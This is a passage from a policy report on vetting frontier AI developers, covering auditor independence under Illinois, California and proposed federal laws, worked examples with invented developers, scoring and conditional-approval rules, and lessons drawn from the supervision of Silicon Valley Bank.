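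| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Any competent third party | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | Compliance with the developer's own framework | The public, the Commerce Department and attorneys general, with redactions |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Licensed verifiers | Independence from the AI industry | Whether governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough | The Commerce Department and the attorneys general of states that opt in |

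The audit under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to governance vetting. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given the senior people responsible for them enough power. The auditor must also explain any material departure from the law's requirements, describe its methods, disclose its staff's conflicts of interest and sign the result.

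The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and can forbid notes and copies. These restrictions protect secrets but make the audit hard to check, because an inspector who arrived a year later might find no working papers. Officials might also struggle to check it, since DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep a copy. The law exempts unredacted reports in officials' possession from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to hold some.

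The act also doesn't define a "financial interest". Shares would surely count, but a $5 million consulting contract might not. Timing is another weakness, because the duty to follow a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty, 1 January 2028. An auditor who starts that month could judge the design of the controls but would have almost no period of operation under the Illinois law to test. The developer's records under California's law, which has required a similar framework since 2026, could provide some of the missing evidence.

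California's AB 1405 is stricter about who can be the auditor. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI developer needs to comply with state law must register first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor can't evaluate a control that it helped to design or run. It also can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Accountants licensed in California can follow their profession's rules instead.

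An earlier version of the law would have banned auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could write a lenient report and apply for a job with the client a few days later.

Registration doesn't establish an auditor's quality. An auditor submits a description of up to 500 words, its certifications and its procedures, and the state must publish a notice that a listing is not an endorsement. Officials can investigate complaints and remove an auditor, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections. It requires auditors to keep the documents supporting their conclusions for ten years. An auditor that wanted one audit to serve both states could have trouble keeping those documents if the developer used its right under Illinois law to forbid copies.

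SB 813 adds a more selective, voluntary status for auditors. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider their technical skill and freedom from the client's control, and develop procedures for suspending them. Designated organizations will report each year on their methods and funding. A developer can cite an audit in a lawsuit, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

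The June 2026 version of the bill proposed a new state commission on AI safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law instead gives the work to the existing agency and has it consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the subject, but their employers will be the verifiers' clients.

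### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of auditor

The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly compliance audit of every developer that has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that the auditor would need only basic competence, not a licence.

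Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the verifier would continuously assess the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, and could see unredacted records at any time. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much harder to audit than compliance because two honest verifiers could disagree about both.

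The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. A verifier would therefore risk its whole business by going easy on one client. However, it might also protect itself by listing every conceivable defect, and the developer could then miss the serious ones. Verifiers would have to disclose where their money comes from, and Congress's audit office would report every year on how independent they are.

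OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer has reason to want audits that customers believe, but also to prefer hiring the verifier itself.

### Choosing the assessor and the standard

Under the White House Accord, a company can choose both its assessor and the standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for not defining who is qualified to assess developers, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had designed its controls and agree with it to leave the largest risks out of scope. Customers could still take the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

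Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her company would benefit if the signatories adopted the minimum qualifications and accreditation she recommends. She describes the gap accurately, though her remedy deserves more suspicion. Accreditation can show that a firm has sound procedures, but criteria that reward long experience of cybersecurity audits could exclude a small group that is better at testing models.

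### Levels of assurance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, works on standards for such audits but doesn't plan to carry them out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditor relies substantially on information from the company. At the highest, auditors check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them, so that governments could rely on the results in a treaty. The paper treats the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

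The proposals cover governance as well as models. Under them, an audit checks a developer's safety and security claims and compares its systems and practices with relevant standards, preferably across the whole company. But they aren't a fit and proper test, and an auditor could reach a high level of assurance without judging whether a director is competent.

The assurance levels would make it harder to pass off a quick review as a deep one. In the hypothetical case of the discarded test runs, an auditor who accepted the evaluation team's report would have offered little assurance, while one who counted jobs on the computing cluster would have offered more. But a level only describes how far to trust a conclusion. An assessor still has to check what the conclusion covers, because a developer could obtain high assurance on its network security and none on who may discard a test run.

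### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for months or years instead of visiting once. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

The announcements don't show that an evaluator has started work at either company. An assessor should count a pledge as carried out only when the developer has named the evaluator, signed a contract with it, and given its staff working accounts on the systems they are meant to watch. The assessor should then check whether those staff can report outside the company without its permission. A single review, such as METR's earlier work on Anthropic's sabotage report, doesn't meet the pledge.

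Embedding evaluators with a developer would help most with things that leave little trace. Someone who had sat with the evaluation team during the invented test would have known about the first twelve runs without asking. But people who share an office with the staff they watch may come to see problems as those staff do. This risk is familiar from banking, where the OCC keeps examiners inside the largest banks. Embedded evaluators may also start helping to fix what they find, which is useful but makes them unsuitable to audit the fix. A developer could rotate them every year or two and hire a different organisation for its formal audit.

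### A checklist applied to one auditor

Suppose Birch, the invented developer whose smaller model is very good at breaking into networks, hires Elm, an invented assurance firm. Elm has yearly revenue of $40 million and a profit of $4 million. Birch pays Elm $3 million for the safety audit and $5 million for help writing security procedures.

| What to check | Where to look | What the assessor finds |
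|---|---|---|
| Share of income | The auditor's accounts and all its contracts with the developer and its affiliates | $8 million of $40 million, or 20 percent |
| Past employment | CVs of the audit team, and of the developer's staff who came from the auditor | One of eight team members left Birch's security team seven months ago |
| Equity and model credits | Holdings of the firm, the team and their families; agreements on free access | The lead auditor owns $300,000 of Birch shares; Birch gives Elm $2 million of credits a year, and the audit uses $500,000 |
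| Control over scope | Successive drafts of the contract, and who asked for each change | Birch limited the audit to test results that reached the board |
| Right to publish | The confidentiality and approval clauses | Elm needs Birch's consent to publish anything |

The international ethics code for accountants treats a listed client that provides more than 15 percent of a firm's fees for two consecutive years as a threat to independence, and generally requires the firm to resign if this continues for five years. Birch's share of Elm's fees is over 15 percent even without the credits. Elm needs free access to the model to do the audit, so $500,000 of the credits doesn't threaten its independence. But Elm can spend the other $1.5 million on work for other clients, so those credits are effectively income and bring Birch's share to about 23 percent.

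The share of profit is more revealing. If Elm lost Birch's $8 million in fees and could cut its costs by 60 percent of that amount, or $4.8 million, its profit would fall by 80 percent, from $4 million to $800,000. If Elm replaced the consulting with equally profitable work outside AI, Birch would provide 7.5 percent of Elm's revenue, and losing the audit would cut Elm's profit by 30 percent. Elm's partners would still notice that loss, but the firm could survive losing Birch over an honest report.

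A client's fees can threaten an auditor's independence even when they are a small share of a large audit firm's revenue. The fees Enron paid were well under 1 percent of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen would have passed a 15 percent test. The assessor should also ask how much of the lead auditor's own business comes from the client.

The state laws would cover some of Elm's problems. The lead auditor's shares probably count as a financial interest under Illinois law. In California, Elm couldn't audit the procedures it wrote, and the recent Birch employee couldn't work on a security audit. Even if the consulting contract ended, Elm would still be judging its own work, so Birch would need another firm to audit those procedures.

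The limit on scope is the most damaging finding. If Birch had discarded twelve runs before reporting to the board, Elm could give a clean opinion without learning of them. The auditor should set the scope with the safety committee, and the report should list every exclusion and who asked for it.

An auditor may learn how to get past a model's safeguards, so the developer needs limited control over what the auditor publishes. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the report because METR had seen sensitive information. A better contract would let the developer remove only defined secrets, within a fixed period such as 30 days. The auditor could then state publicly whether the removals had changed the report's meaning, and send the full version to the vetting body.

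### The shortage of suitable firms

Few firms could pass this checklist and also do the work. Desai thinks neither technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, nor assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence, have enough background for every part of an audit. Many evaluators have worked for a frontier developer or hope to. The large accounting firms have the staff, but some have commercial ties to developers. PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Claude available to more than 470,000 employees.

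Conflicts of interest can quickly shrink the pool of independent auditors. If six firms can audit a developer, but two have advised it, one resells its models and one has just hired half of the developer's former safety team, only two are left. A rule that made the developer change auditors every few years would soon use up those two.

Several firms can combine their skills in one audit. Illinois lets an auditor contract with safety experts, and the FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract specialised parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. For example, an accounting firm could examine who approved a release while a small testing group checked the results. Each subcontractor needs the same independence check as the lead auditor, because an outside expert, such as a virologist judging the biology tests, may own shares in the developer.

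Changing who chooses and pays the auditor is the safeguard with the best evidence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

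The experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't separate the effect of the central fund from that of the repeated measurements. It is also easier to measure smoke twice than to repeat a judgment about whether a chief risk officer has enough authority. And random assignment does little when only two firms are suitable. A vetting body could still collect the fees, choose the auditor from the firms that pass the checklist, and send a second team to redo a few tests. If no firm passes, it could use its own staff for the most sensitive part, or accept a specialist with a conflict of interest for a single technical question and publish the conflict with the answer.

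## Deciding on an application and keeping approval current

A vetting body has to turn its findings on a developer's board, staff, controls and auditor into one decision. Cedar, the invented developer whose very large model only its own researchers use, wants to start a training run about three times as large as its last one. It has temporary permission to keep using its existing model until the vetting body decides.

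### Cedar's file and timetable

Cedar's application contains:

- its charter, bylaws and shareholder agreements, and two years of safety committee minutes
- a work history, references and a statement of responsibilities for each person who needs approval
- declarations of interests, bonus contracts, and agreements with investors who also supply computing power
- a list of safety, security and compliance posts, with vacancies, departures and time records
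- its safety framework, internal audit reports, and logs from the controls it relies on
- the external auditor's contract, fees and latest report
- a plan for the new run, including who can stop it

| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks before filing | Cedar meets the vetting body and shows it a draft |
| 0 | Cedar files |
| 1 | The body accepts the file as complete or returns it with a list of what is missing |
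| 2 to 5 | Assessors check backgrounds and interview directors and executives |
| 4 to 8 | Assessors visit Cedar, test its controls and question its auditor |
| 9 | Cedar receives the draft findings |
| 11 | Cedar's reply is due |
| 12 | The body decides |

Twelve weeks is shorter than the 120 days the FDIC allows for its first decision on a new bank, but a vetting body for AI would have far fewer applicants. The clock should stop only while Cedar is answering a written question. The body should publish how long the clock was stopped, because leaving out long pauses can make a review look faster than it was.

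The assessors score each item from 1 to 5:

| Item | Main finding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Four of seven directors are independent, and the safety committee halted a run for three weeks last year | 5 |
| Executives | All have relevant experience and answered detailed questions about their duties | 5 |
| Conflicts of interest | A director with shares in Cedar's cloud supplier didn't vote on its contract but stayed for the discussion | 4 |
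| Staff | Cedar has filled 26 of 28 safety and security posts, but reviews run about a week late | 4 |
| Internal controls | Staff began 45 of 120 new internal uses of the model without prior approval, and the head of internal audit left five months ago | 1 |
| External auditor | The firm earns 3 percent of its income from Cedar and found the missing approvals itself | 5 |

Under Cedar's framework, the head of security must approve each new internal use, such as letting the model run code on the cluster that will train its successor. In 31 cases nobody approved the use, and in 14 the approval came after the use had started. The external auditor told the safety committee about these cases three weeks before Cedar filed. The committee ordered a fix, which isn't finished.

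### Averaging or a minimum for each item

Cedar's scores total 24 and average 4.0. Cedar passes if the pass mark is an average of 3.5, but fails if it must score at least 3 on every item.

Averaging lets a high score on one item offset a low score on another. A strong board makes Cedar more likely to fix its approvals, but it doesn't make the 45 unapproved uses any safer. Giving internal controls more weight would bring Cedar below 3.5 only if they counted for more than about 31 percent of the total, because the other five scores average 4.6.

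A minimum for each item can be too strict, because one mistaken score is enough to fail a sound developer. If assessors wrongly fail a sound item 10 percent of the time, a developer with six sound items has a 53 percent chance of passing (0.9<sup>6</sup>). Having a second assessor independently confirm each failing score would raise this to 94 percent. But more real failures would be missed, because both assessors would have to spot them. If each spots 90 percent of real failures, together they would confirm only 81 percent.

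US bank supervisors have relaxed a minimum rule of this kind. The Federal Reserve rates the parent companies of the largest banks on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Two of the four possible ratings are satisfactory. Of the others, "Deficient-1" means that defects put a company's future soundness at significant risk, and "Deficient-2" means that they already threaten its soundness. A company used to need satisfactory ratings on all three components to count as "well managed", a status that lets it make some acquisitions without prior approval. The Federal Reserve's *Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System* (2025), in effect since January 2026, lets a company keep that status with one Deficient-1 rating. Two Deficient-1 ratings, or one Deficient-2, still disqualify it.

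Under the old rule, 23 of 36 large banks had failing ratings at the end of 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Risks Bank Blowups With Ratings Changes, Critics Warn* (2025). In Bowman (2025), *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework Proposal*, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision objected that banks with ample capital and liquidity were getting failing ratings. But a trade group for small banks concluded that so many failing ratings called for tougher supervision.

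The Federal Reserve's board adopted the change by six votes to one, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). The dissenter, Michael Barr, argued that a bank with deficient governance should not count as well managed, whatever its other ratings. He also criticized his colleagues for passing over a compromise in which examiners would give each company an overall rating, as they already do for individual banks (Barr, 2025, *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework*). The overall rating is not an arithmetic average, so one very bad component can outweigh several good ones.

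Jeremy Kress, a former Federal Reserve lawyer, pointed out that under the new rule the parent of Silicon Valley Bank would still have counted as well managed when the bank collapsed in March 2023, because its only unsatisfactory rating was a Deficient-1 for governance and controls. The Federal Reserve replied that the failure involved much more than the company's well-managed status. That is true, since the company lost the status in August 2022 and the bank still failed. But the reply doesn't explain why such a company should have kept the status.

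A vetting body for AI should set a minimum score for each item and have a second assessor confirm any failing score. A bank with weak governance has capital to absorb some of the losses from its mistakes, whereas nothing else in Cedar's file would limit the harm from a dangerous internal use. Cedar might fail even under the Federal Reserve's looser rule, because a score of 1 out of 5 is closer to Deficient-2 than to Deficient-1.

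Either rule leaves room for judgment, so an assessor who wants to approve Cedar can turn a 2 into a 3. Much also depends on how the body divides the items. If it combined staff with internal controls, the assessors might give the pair a 3, and Cedar would pass. Kugler (2025), in *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework Proposal*, raised a similar problem with the Federal Reserve's plan, under which a company could have several deficiencies within one component and still count as well managed. Published descriptions of each score would limit assessors' discretion. For example, a description might cap the score for controls at 2 if staff skipped more than one approval in ten.

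### Approval, conditions, refusal or withdrawal

Cedar can't have full approval because it fails the minimum. The vetting body could still grant conditional approval if the developer can soon repair the defect and the body can contain the danger in the meantime. It should refuse when no limit would contain the danger, for instance if the chief executive had misled the board or the main owner wouldn't let the safety committee stop a run. A refusal would block the new run, and the body would decide separately whether staff could keep using the existing model.

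It could also invite Cedar to withdraw and file again later. This makes sense if the application will soon be out of date, perhaps because the chief executive is leaving. The invitation should be in writing and name the item that failed, and Cedar should be free to insist on a formal decision.

Here the body chooses conditional approval. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be specific enough for outsiders to verify and audit. An order to "strengthen internal controls promptly" would not be. These two conditions would:

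> **Condition 1.** Until a head of internal audit approved by the vetting body starts work, no more than 40 people may use the model, and no copy of it may have internet access. Every Monday, Cedar will send the vetting body the list of users from its access system. If the post is still empty 12 weeks after this decision, all use of the model except safety testing must stop.

> **Condition 2.** Cedar may not start the new training run until its external auditor has checked at least 29 consecutive new internal uses, over at least eight weeks, and found that the head of security approved every one in advance. The auditor must take the list of uses from the system that runs the model. One missing approval restarts the count.

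A control that failed one time in ten would be unlikely to produce 29 clean approvals in a row. At last year's rate, Cedar would need nearly 13 weeks to start that many new uses, and perhaps longer with only 40 users. The eight-week minimum stops Cedar from rushing through 29 trivial uses.

Both conditions burden Cedar until it fixes the defect. In his letter introducing the Federal Reserve (2023) review of Silicon Valley Bank, Barr raised similar ideas for banks with weak controls, including requiring extra capital or limiting executives' incentive pay until the controls improve. A vetting body could likewise freeze the bonuses of the executives responsible for a repair.

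### Reasons, appeals and secrets

The decision should give each item's score, the evidence for it, and what would have earned a pass. Developers had no such guidance in June 2026, when the US government was restricting new models. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. He predicted officials would keep refusing until they had a standard.

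An applicant that FINRA turns down can appeal to a FINRA committee, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Cedar's first appeal should go to people who took no part in the original decision. They should rule within perhaps four weeks, because Cedar may be paying for computers it can't use. The cap on internal use should stay in force during the appeal, since Cedar could otherwise do what the body considers dangerous before the appeal is decided.

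The public version of the decision could reveal that Cedar skipped approvals and lost its head of internal audit, but it should leave out training methods, questions used to test for dangerous abilities, and details of any weakness in Cedar's network. The full version would go to Cedar, the appeal panel and any court, which could hear the sensitive parts in private. US freedom of information law specifically exempts bank examination reports, and Congress could give AI vetting reports the same protection.

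The vetting body would be a target for spies, so it should hold as few secrets as possible. Assessors could read the most sensitive files at Cedar and leave sealed copies there, and the body would keep only a digital fingerprint of each file.

Secrecy can also protect the vetting body from embarrassment. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve released supervisory records it normally keeps confidential, as the *Preface* (2023) to its review explains. A vetting body could promise in advance to publish its file after a serious incident, removing only the technical secrets.

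### Events that reopen an approval

Approval should expire after a fixed period, say 18 months, and some events should reopen it sooner. Banks have comparable duties for most of these events.

| Event | What Cedar must do | Effect on approval | Nearest duty for banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chief executive | Apply 30 working days before the start date | No new large run until the body approves the person | Large EU banks apply 30 working days ahead |
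| New controlling owner | Give 60 days' notice | Full review; approval lapses if the sale closes without consent | Buyers of US banks give 60 days' notice |
| Vacant control post | Report it within two working days | Limits on internal use after 4 weeks; no new runs after 12 | A British stand-in can serve for 12 weeks while the firm applies for a successor's approval |
| Serious incident | Report it within 24 hours | Affected work stops while the body reviews the controls involved | US banks report serious computer incidents within 36 hours |
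| Large jump in capability | Report it before more staff use the model | Review of staff, security and controls | US banks face tougher rules above $100 billion in assets |

Under the US Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, anyone who wants to acquire 25 percent or more of any class of a bank's voting shares must notify the bank's regulator. Regulators often presume control at 10 percent. They have 60 days to object and can extend that period. They can block a buyer whose competence, integrity or finances would endanger the bank. British law requires consent at 10 percent and again at 20, 30 and 50 percent.

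Reporting thresholds based on the size of a shareholding would not cover some changes at AI developers, such as Anthropic's founders losing their special share. A developer should therefore also report any change in who can appoint or remove directors.

The vetting body could ask for a copy of any incident report a developer must send to California or New York. Illinois has also passed a law covering incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

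A jump in capability is the hardest event to define, because computing power alone is a poor measure of what a model can do. The body could instead use the developer's own tests for dangerous capabilities, and reopen approval when a model completes a task that none of its predecessors could, such as breaking into a well-defended network. The approval should require the developer to run the full set of tests at fixed intervals.

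### Silicon Valley Bank's missing chief risk officer

Supervisors found serious defects in how Silicon Valley Bank was run but still acted too late. The bank, which served mainly technology and life science companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own work seven weeks later.

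A larger team took over the bank's supervision in 2021 and considered a Deficient-1 rating for governance that autumn. But the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before, and officials decided they needed more evidence, according to the chapter on supervision by the Federal Reserve. In May 2022 the new team reported serious failings in the board, risk management and internal audit. The downgrade came in August, about nine months after the team first discussed it.

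SVB's chief risk officer left in April 2022, after both the bank and its supervisors concluded that the officer lacked experience of large banks. A committee of senior risk staff, many of them new, ran the department while the bank searched for a successor. SVB (2023) announced the appointment of Kim Olson on 4 January, about eight months after the vacancy began.

Supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a breach of federal rules. They chose not to because the bank was actively searching, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. Their patience was understandable, since a hurried bank might hire the wrong person. Other banks have had long vacancies too. In ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023), a former risk chief of a Citigroup division says his post had been open for eight months before he joined. But supervisors could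 have given the bank time to search while restricting its risk-taking or ordering an independent review. Cedar's first condition works this way, because it depends on whether the post is filled, however hard Cedar is searching.

After the downgrade, supervisors spent more than seven months on an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Officials had met in January 2023 to discuss the bank's ratings and left governance at Deficient-1, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

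The review blames a culture of consensus and pressure on supervisors to gather more proof before acting. It also found that supervisors had let strong financial results offset weak governance, in effect averaging the two.

Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues instead that supervisors focused on processes rather than material risks. The open findings partly support this. Rising interest rates had caused large losses on the bank's investments, yet only one of the 31 findings concerned interest rate risk, and supervisors issued it less than four months before the failure. But six others concerned liquidity, and a stronger board might have noticed the interest rate problem on its own. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, recommended guidance that would make supervisors assess both future risks and relevant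 financial indicators.

Filling the post sooner might not have saved the bank, because the previous chief risk officer had also failed to see that its risk programme was ineffective. The review acknowledges that it was written quickly and with the benefit of hindsight.

### How fast a vetting body would have to act

Supervisors took nine months to downgrade Silicon Valley Bank. A similar delay could do more harm at a frontier developer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release every 110 days, and at that rate a developer could release two or three models in nine months.

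More staff alone wouldn't prevent this. By December 2022 the Federal Reserve had 15 full-time supervisors for this one bank, and they still needed agreement from several other offices before they could act. A vetting body should settle as much as possible in advance. For example, if the approval already limits internal use once a control post has been empty for four weeks, nobody has to argue for the limit when that happens.

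Incidents need a faster procedure. A duty officer could freeze one activity, such as a particular training run, within hours. The freeze should end after 14 days unless a panel renews it and gives written reasons. Without this limit, freezes could be used for political ends. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that critics of Hassabis's proposed testing body already fear it would give Washington a smoother way to switch models off.

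Ordinary releases need only a short check in the 30 days before release, because the body has already approved the company. Five developers each releasing a model every 110 days would need about 17 checks a year. If each check takes four people three weeks, the checks would take about 200 person-weeks a year. Full reviews of all five developers every 18 months, with eight people working for 12 weeks on each, would add 320 person-weeks a year. About 12 assessors, each working 45 weeks a year, could do both.

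If three developers planned releases for the same month, the checks would occupy all 12 staff for three weeks, leaving nobody to respond to an incident. The body could borrow trained examiners from a bank regulator, or let a developer whose last two checks were clean release its model after giving notice and be checked afterwards. It shouldn't allow early release for Cedar until Cedar has met both its conditions, or for any developer whose new model is much more capable than its last.
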